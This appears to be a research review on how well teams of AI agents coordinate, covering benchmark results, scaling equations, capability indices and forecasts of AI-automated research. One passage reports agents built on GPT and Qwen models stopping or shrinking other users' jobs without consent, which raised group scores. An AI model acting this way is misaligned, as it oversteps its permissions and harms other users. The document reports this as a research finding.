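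Agents were less likely to act in larger teams. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took at least one action, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen. On average, a team of sixteen had fewer than two active Sonnet agents, while a team of four had between two and three. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities.

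Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, because it freed up the budget. A model that doesn't interfere with other users' jobs can therefore look worse at cooperating if only the group's total is measured.

The clinic allows a comparison across five models. Agents for urgent patients have to find appointments on a full calendar, which means moving routine patients to another day. The facts about a patient arrive either in one call or across several, for example from relatives. The scores are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without a routine patient permanently losing theirs.

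| Model | One agent, scattered facts | Team, scattered facts | Loss in points, scattered facts | Loss in points, facts in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 14.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 35.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 25.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The loss from teamwork does not shrink with capability here. When the facts were scattered, Sol performed best as a single agent but lost the most from teamwork, more than Terra, a weaker model from the same family. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 lost almost the same amount, although Opus scored 25 points higher alone. When one call contained all the facts, Opus lost more than Sonnet.

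In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed a patient with scattered facts, some agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information wasn't the main problem. Opus agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Over both kinds of scenario, Opus teams did better without direct messages, when they had only the calendar and shared patient notes (81.0% compared with 69.5%).

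### Is cooperation a separate ability?

Davidson and colleagues call collaboration "a distinct axis of capability" that current training does not capture well. The coding pairs support a modest version of this claim, that skill at the task does not guarantee skill at cooperating. Two agents that can each write their own feature still fail half the time when they work together.

It is harder to show that cooperation is one ability. In the information game, Claude Sonnet 4 came second and o3 came second to last. In the maze, pairs of o3 agents scored 0.88 and pairs of Sonnet 4 agents scored 0.48. A single scale of cooperative skill can't easily explain that reversal. o3 seems to have been good at describing things clearly, which the maze rewards, but bad at being generous, which the game rewards. Stopping a less important job and acting on what a partner has just said may be separate skills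 too.

These skills could also depend on capability in different ways. The ability to describe a maze clearly mostly improves with general capability, as you would expect, because it is close to what language models already learn. Willingness to share depends more on how a company trains a model to treat others, and a stronger model can easily be less willing. That would explain why capability seems to help in the maze and in Anthropic's experiment with scattered information, but not in the information game.

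The evidence for any of these patterns is still thin. Only Davidson and colleagues tested many models from one company (ten from OpenAI) over a wide range of capability. Most of the models in the game and the maze date from 2025.

### Better rules instead of better models

In these experiments, the models may be good enough but the teams badly organized. Simple rules produced some large gains. In the information game, spelling out the best strategy raised DeepSeek-R1 from 46% to 82%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro under the same instructions. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller, and book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 teams and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5 teams. A Sonnet team with these rules beat a single Opus agent without them, which scored 84%. The single agents never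 received the rules, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is better than one agent when both have them.

Some failures had even less to do with the model, because they involved delayed messages. In the group bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Either that user's agent or another agent could place the order. In at least 94% of cases, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the request had arrived by the time of the order in only 47 to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with a software rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of the failed Sonnet 5 runs succeeded, compared with about 46% and 30% when they were rerun without it.

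CooperBench's May 2026 run is the best evidence that organization helps in coding. GPT-5.5 teams with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad solved 61% of the tasks, compared with 56% for one agent and 51% for an ordinary pair. The benefit came from the shared record rather than from talking. On a sample of 50 tasks, the full system solved 62%, compared with 33% without the scratchpad, 42% without the task list and 70% without the rules for communication. The lead also merged the two features and tested the result, so these agents were no longer equals.

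But rules don't remove the differences between models. When all eight models had the best strategy in their instructions, their scores in the information game still ranged from 10% to 82%. Khatua and colleagues found that optimizing the prompts helped coding pairs only marginally. In the shared-budget setting, having a lead rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the single agent, but not teams of sixteen. Each setting also needed its own remedy. In the group bookings, letting only a lead place the order worked no better than trying again.

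Someone also has to come up with the right rules. In the mazes, o3 invented a small protocol in its opening message, and the protocol still worked after o3 had left. If stronger models can do this reliably for harder tasks, rules will improve along with models, and the two readings will be hard to tell apart.

### What training for cooperation could do to the curve

Khatua and colleagues, who created CooperBench, expect training, not better prompting, to solve the problem, Stanford HAI reports. They propose rewarding models for successful coordination when each agent can see only part of the situation. Such training could change how the benefit of coordination grows, for reasons that have little to do with general capability.

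Suppose a team scores a fraction k of what one agent would score with access to everything the team has. Three successively stronger models score 20, 50 and 80% alone. If k is 0.5 for all of them, the team loses 10, 25 and 40 points. The strongest model seems to be the worst at teamwork, although all three cooperate equally well. Now suppose the developer also trains the newer models to cooperate, so that k rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1. The loss is 10 points, then 12.5, then zero. On a graph against capability, this would look like a sudden improvement in teamwork, and someone who saw only the graph might attribute it to the model's intelligence.

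Researchers could separate the two causes by training a copy of a model to cooperate, then running both versions alone and in pairs. They could use an open Qwen model and the fine-tuned version of it that CooperBench has released under the name "cooperator".

This kind of training can stop a team from doing worse than a single agent, but on many of these tasks it can't make the team do much better. Two agents who each hold half of a map and share it perfectly still know no more than one agent who has the whole map. To do better, a team needs some other advantage, such as more working time or an extra check on the result. CooperBench's structured teams, which beat the single agent by about 6 points, probably had both.

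## How far the tested range reaches, and what goes wrong beyond it

Kim and colleagues tested their equation on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, none of which they had used to fit it. All three have an index of 75, so the equation gives the same predictions for each. That index is just above the 71 of GPT-5, the strongest of the original nine models. The test used only BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark of finding information across many websites.

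| Setup | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Centralized team | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralized team | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Independent team | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Hybrid team | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The team predictions, which Kim and colleagues describe as well calibrated, were off by 6.1 points on average, compared with 13.8 for the single-agent predictions. But any error in the predicted single-agent score carries over in full into the predicted benefit of coordination. The equation predicts that, compared with a single agent, a centralized team would score 4 points lower, a decentralized team 2.5 points lower, an independent team 11 points lower and a hybrid team 4 points higher. It correctly predicted whether coordination would help or hurt in only 3 of the 12 cases.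 The predicted benefits were off by 9.4 points on average, whereas predicting no benefit for any team would have been off by 7.

### Why the predictions failed

The single agents scored 7, 16 and 18 points below the prediction. Kim and colleagues attribute this to extending a linear fit beyond the models it was based on, but that explains only part of the error. Their capability coefficient adds roughly 1.3 points of score per index point, so the step from 71 to 75 raised the prediction by about 5 points. Even with no gain beyond 71, the prediction would have been about 47%, which is close to GPT-5.2's score but 11 and 13 points too high for the Gemini models. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

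The capability index is probably the bigger problem, because none of the eight tests behind it involves searching the web. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but found only 34% of the answers in this web-search test. A forecast based on a general index can therefore be wrong about a model's score when working alone on a particular task by more than most teams gain or lose by working together.

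The equation also predicted that the hybrid team would come first for all three models, but it came fourth out of five with GPT-5.2 and tied for second with both Gemini models. Kim and colleagues think the equation doesn't capture how much the extra communication in hybrid teams hurts their performance when the models are strong. The two terms that let the benefit of coordination vary with capability may have made this error worse. One term involves efficiency and the other messages per turn, and both have negative coefficients. Hybrid teams have the lowest efficiency and send fewer messages per turn than centralized or decentralized teams, so their predicted rank improves as the capability index rises. Neither coefficient is distinguishable from zero. Errors in the coefficients have little effect on predictions near the average index of 57.5, but the effect grows with distance from that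 average.

Kim and colleagues report that, within the tested range, the equation picked the best team setup in 87% of held-out cases. Those cases came from the same nine models and six benchmarks as the rest of the data, so the equation only had to fill gaps between known results. With new models, it was right zero times out of three.

The three models also gained very different amounts from coordination. The best team beat the single agent by 6.7% for GPT-5.2, 38.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 41.2% for Gemini 3.0 Flash (3, 14 and 14 points). A forecast based on the index alone would predict the same gain for all three, so it would be off by several points for some of them even if we knew the true curve. The test also added only one new index value, so it can't show how steep the curve is above 71 or whether it bends.

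The single-agent baseline was a better predictor. With GPT-5.2, which scored 45% alone, the four teams averaged 2.5 points less than the single agent. With the two Gemini models, which scored in the mid-thirties alone, the teams averaged 8.5 and 7 points more. This fits the 45% rule, although chance variation in the single-agent runs would produce some of the same pattern. However, getting a baseline requires running the new model on the task, whereas a forecast from the index is supposed to work in advance.

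### An index that keeps changing

Extending the curve to the models of late 2026 would first require scores for those models on the same scale. Kim and colleagues averaged eight tests, following version 3.0 of the Intelligence Index, from September 2025. By November 2026 the index had reached version 5.0.1 and no longer included any of the eight, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 in January, IFBench in June, GPQA Diamond in September, and SciCode, the long-context test and Humanity's Last Exam in October. The index does include a successor to Humanity's Last Exam, called HLE-Diamond.

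The scores changed substantially as a result. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 in the Google and MIT study, but The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google...* reports a score of 48 on version 4.0. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in its launch announcement (June 2026), 60 in July, and 50 on version 4.3 in September.

Rescaling the old curve would not be enough, because the scores changed unevenly. In July, Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (60 against 59). In September it was three points ahead (50 against 47), even though scores had fallen overall. Rounding may account for some of the wider gap.

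Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared directly. The leaders on version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 53, which would make them weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 55, on the axis that Kim and colleagues used. Running the old tests on the new models would put them on the same scale but wouldn't help much, because GPT-5.2 already scores 99% on AIME 2025 and around 90% on several of the others, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

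### From GPT-5 to the models of late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures this distance better, because adding a new test doesn't reset every model's score. The index fixes GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5 reached 161 in June 2026, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026.

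The best models are therefore 24 points above the strongest model in the Google and MIT experiment. The tested range probably covers about 20 points, if its weakest models are roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130. A forecast for late 2026 would have to extrapolate by more than the width of the tested range.

The three-model test reached only 4 index points beyond the tested range. Kim and colleagues describe this as an extrapolation of about 5.6%, dividing the 4 points by 71. Dividing by the width of the tested range, 29 points, is more informative and gives 14%. By the same measure, the best models of late 2026 are about 120% beyond the range.

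### Three curves that agree inside the range

A small calculation shows how much the choice of curve matters over that distance. Let x be 0 for the weakest model in the tested range and 1 for the strongest, and suppose that the coordination benefit in points follows one of these three curves:

saturating: 15.625 × (1 − 0.36^x)

linear: 10x

accelerating: 5.625 × (0.36^(−x) − 1)

The numbers are invented so that all three curves start at 0 and reach 10 points at the top of the range. The three-model test corresponds to x = 1.14. On Epoch's scale, the best models of late 2026 are at about x = 2.2.

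| Benefit in points | Bottom of range | Middle of range | Top of range | Three-model test | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 0 | 6.3 | 10 | 10.7 | 14 |
| Linear | 0 | 5.0 | 10 | 11.4 | 22 |
| Accelerating | 0 | 3.8 | 10 | 12.4 | 48 |

Within the tested range, both bent curves stay within about a point of the straight line. If individual models deviate from the true curve by about 5 points, a study would need about 125 models in the middle of the range to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the accelerating curve from the straight line, even if the values at both ends were known exactly. The three-model test could not have distinguished them either, because the two are still within 2 points of each other at those models' capability levels, and the measured gains ranged from 3 to 14 points. By late 2026, the accelerating curve is 26 points above the straight line.

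So testing a few current models on the same tasks as the old ones would reveal more about the shape of the curve than testing a hundred more models from 2025. Suitable tasks are hard to find, because a 48-point gain is possible only if the single agent fails at least 48% of the time, and every model from 2025 may score zero on a task that hard for Claude Fable 5.2.

The accelerating curve also can't continue for long, because at x = 3 it gives a benefit of 115 points on a test scored out of 100. On any fixed benchmark, the benefit must eventually stop accelerating, and the tested range doesn't show where.

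### Ten thousand agents and no comparison

The gap is wider still for team size. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, and only with two Gemini models, while Wang and colleagues tested up to 100. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

Kim and colleagues' formula for the number of turns a team takes shows how little the small teams reveal about such a group. For n agents, the formula is

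turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, on tasks that take one agent about seven. For 10,000 agents, it gives 21 million turns. But the formula describes small teams whose members talk constantly, and OpenAI's agents worked very differently. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, which is ten times the average length of an entire run in the Google and MIT experiment.

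The result shows that a very large team can do extremely valuable work. But one success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate above about 5%, and nobody knows what the rate would have been without coordination. It could have been zero, which would make the benefit of coordination enormous, or nearly as high, which would make the benefit small.

A single agent would need about 100 years to use as much compute as ten thousand agents working for 88 hours (880,000 agent-hours), so a compute-matched single agent is not a realistic control here. The feasible control is the one Park and colleagues used, in which the same number of agents work separately. It would still be expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

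Several other things changed during the run. OpenAI started by trying all the open Millennium Prize problems, along with some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of these, a question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. It switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. It also used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

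Any of these steps could have made the difference. Exchanging insights between groups is a form of coordination, but OpenAI's staff directed it, so it isn't clear how much the agents could have managed themselves. OpenAI also concentrated on Navier–Stokes because the Euler result had made it look the most promising, so the outcome is a poor sample of what 10,000 agents can usually do.

### How forecasters count parallel agents

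Forecasts of AI-run research have to account for very large teams, because they usually involve a company running huge numbers of AI researchers at once. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a detailed example. It simulates how much AI speeds up its own development, first by automating coding and then by automating "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

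The model includes a penalty for working in parallel. By default, it raises total coding labor to a power of about 0.5, so a hundred times as much labor counts as only ten times as much. Experiments also need computing power, which limits how much extra coders can speed up research. The modelers are very unsure where that limit is, and their 90% range for the speedup from unlimited coding labor runs from 2 times to about 200 times. In their fastest scenarios, the acceleration usually comes from better research taste rather than from more coding.

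The AI Futures Model uses the same exponent of 0.5 for weak and strong models, so it doesn't assume that better agents coordinate better or that they need teamwork less. At 0.5, ten thousand times as much labor counts as 100 times as much. It would count as 631 times as much if the exponent rose to 0.7 as models improved, and only 16 times as much if the exponent fell to 0.3.

Other forecasts treat parallel work similarly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also applies diminishing returns to both labor and computing power. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) lists diminishing returns to parallel labor among its main parameters. GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses a single set of returns to research to cover both how well the work can be divided and how quickly new ideas get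 harder to find, so a user can't test better or worse teamwork without changing both.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this approach overestimates what large teams can do, because diminishing returns still let research go as fast as you like if you add enough researchers. Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

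Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which depends on the available "parallelization technology", such as Anthropic's agent teams. Suppose current tools can make use of at most 100 agents. Then 10,000 agents are worth 100, the same as under the AI Futures Model's exponent. But a million agents are still worth 100 under the limit, while under the exponent they are worth 1,000. A forecaster with data only on teams of 10,000 could not tell which rule was right.

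What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast the limit rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- The limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers. The usual forecasts of an explosion in progress still hold.
- It rises more slowly than the supply of researchers, but faster than technology as a whole. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- It rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Research speeds up without accelerating indefinitely.

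Trammell's claim that parallelization technology "has not featured at all" in forecasters' models is too strong, because the penalty exponents are a crude version of the same idea. But the ceiling in the AI Futures Model comes from a shortage of computing power, not from the difficulty of coordinating, so more chips would raise it even if the agents kept duplicating each other's work.

The limit could rise a lot when AI replaces human researchers, because copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without each needing years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. But they also share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The evidence on correlated errors supports this worry for current models.

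Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the size of this limit and proposes an experiment to measure it. Increasingly large groups of agents would work on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for the same amount of time. The limit would be the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Trammell would then test how better coordination tools change the limit. Repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger models would also show how the limit changes with capability, which the forecasts depend on and existing studies of teams don't show.

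### The case for extrapolating anyway

Anyone planning for next year's models has to forecast how much teams will help them, since even assuming that the benefit will stay about the same is a forecast. The AI Futures Project argues more generally that forecasts extending measured trends have a better record than intuition alone, and that a model at least makes the assumptions visible, so critics can change them. It accepts that benchmark trends sometimes break, but thinks it reasonable to assume that the length of coding tasks AI can complete will stay on trend for at least a few more years.

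That argument is stronger for the abilities of single agents than for teamwork. METR has measured the length of tasks that models can complete in much the same way for many successive models. No comparable series exists for the coordination benefit, because nearly every study uses its own tasks, budgets and kinds of team. The AI Futures Project's own forecast also shows how much depends on the form of the forecasting model. When the project revised its forecast in December 2025, its median date for fully automated coding moved by about three to five years, and changes to the forecasting model shifted its views more than new evidence did.

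Some of the less precise findings from the Google and MIT experiment did hold for the three newer models. Kim and colleagues checked five findings on each model and counted 11 of the 15 checks as passed and two as partly passed. For example, the best team was always centralized or decentralized, never hybrid. The count is somewhat generous because it treats the capability ceiling as confirmed separately for each model, although a relationship between baselines and benefits can only be seen by comparing several models. Still, avoiding hybrid teams because of their overhead would have led to better choices of team than following the equation.

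Extrapolation is most defensible a short way beyond the tested range, on tasks where someone has already measured how the new model does alone. Further out, forecasting from several curves is safer than relying on one. With the invented numbers above, the forecast for late 2026 would be a benefit of between 14 and 48 points, rather than 22. That range may be too wide for some decisions, but a single reliable result from a model at that level could narrow it considerably. For instance, a measured benefit of 20 points would fit the saturating or the linear curve but would be very hard to reconcile with the accelerating one.
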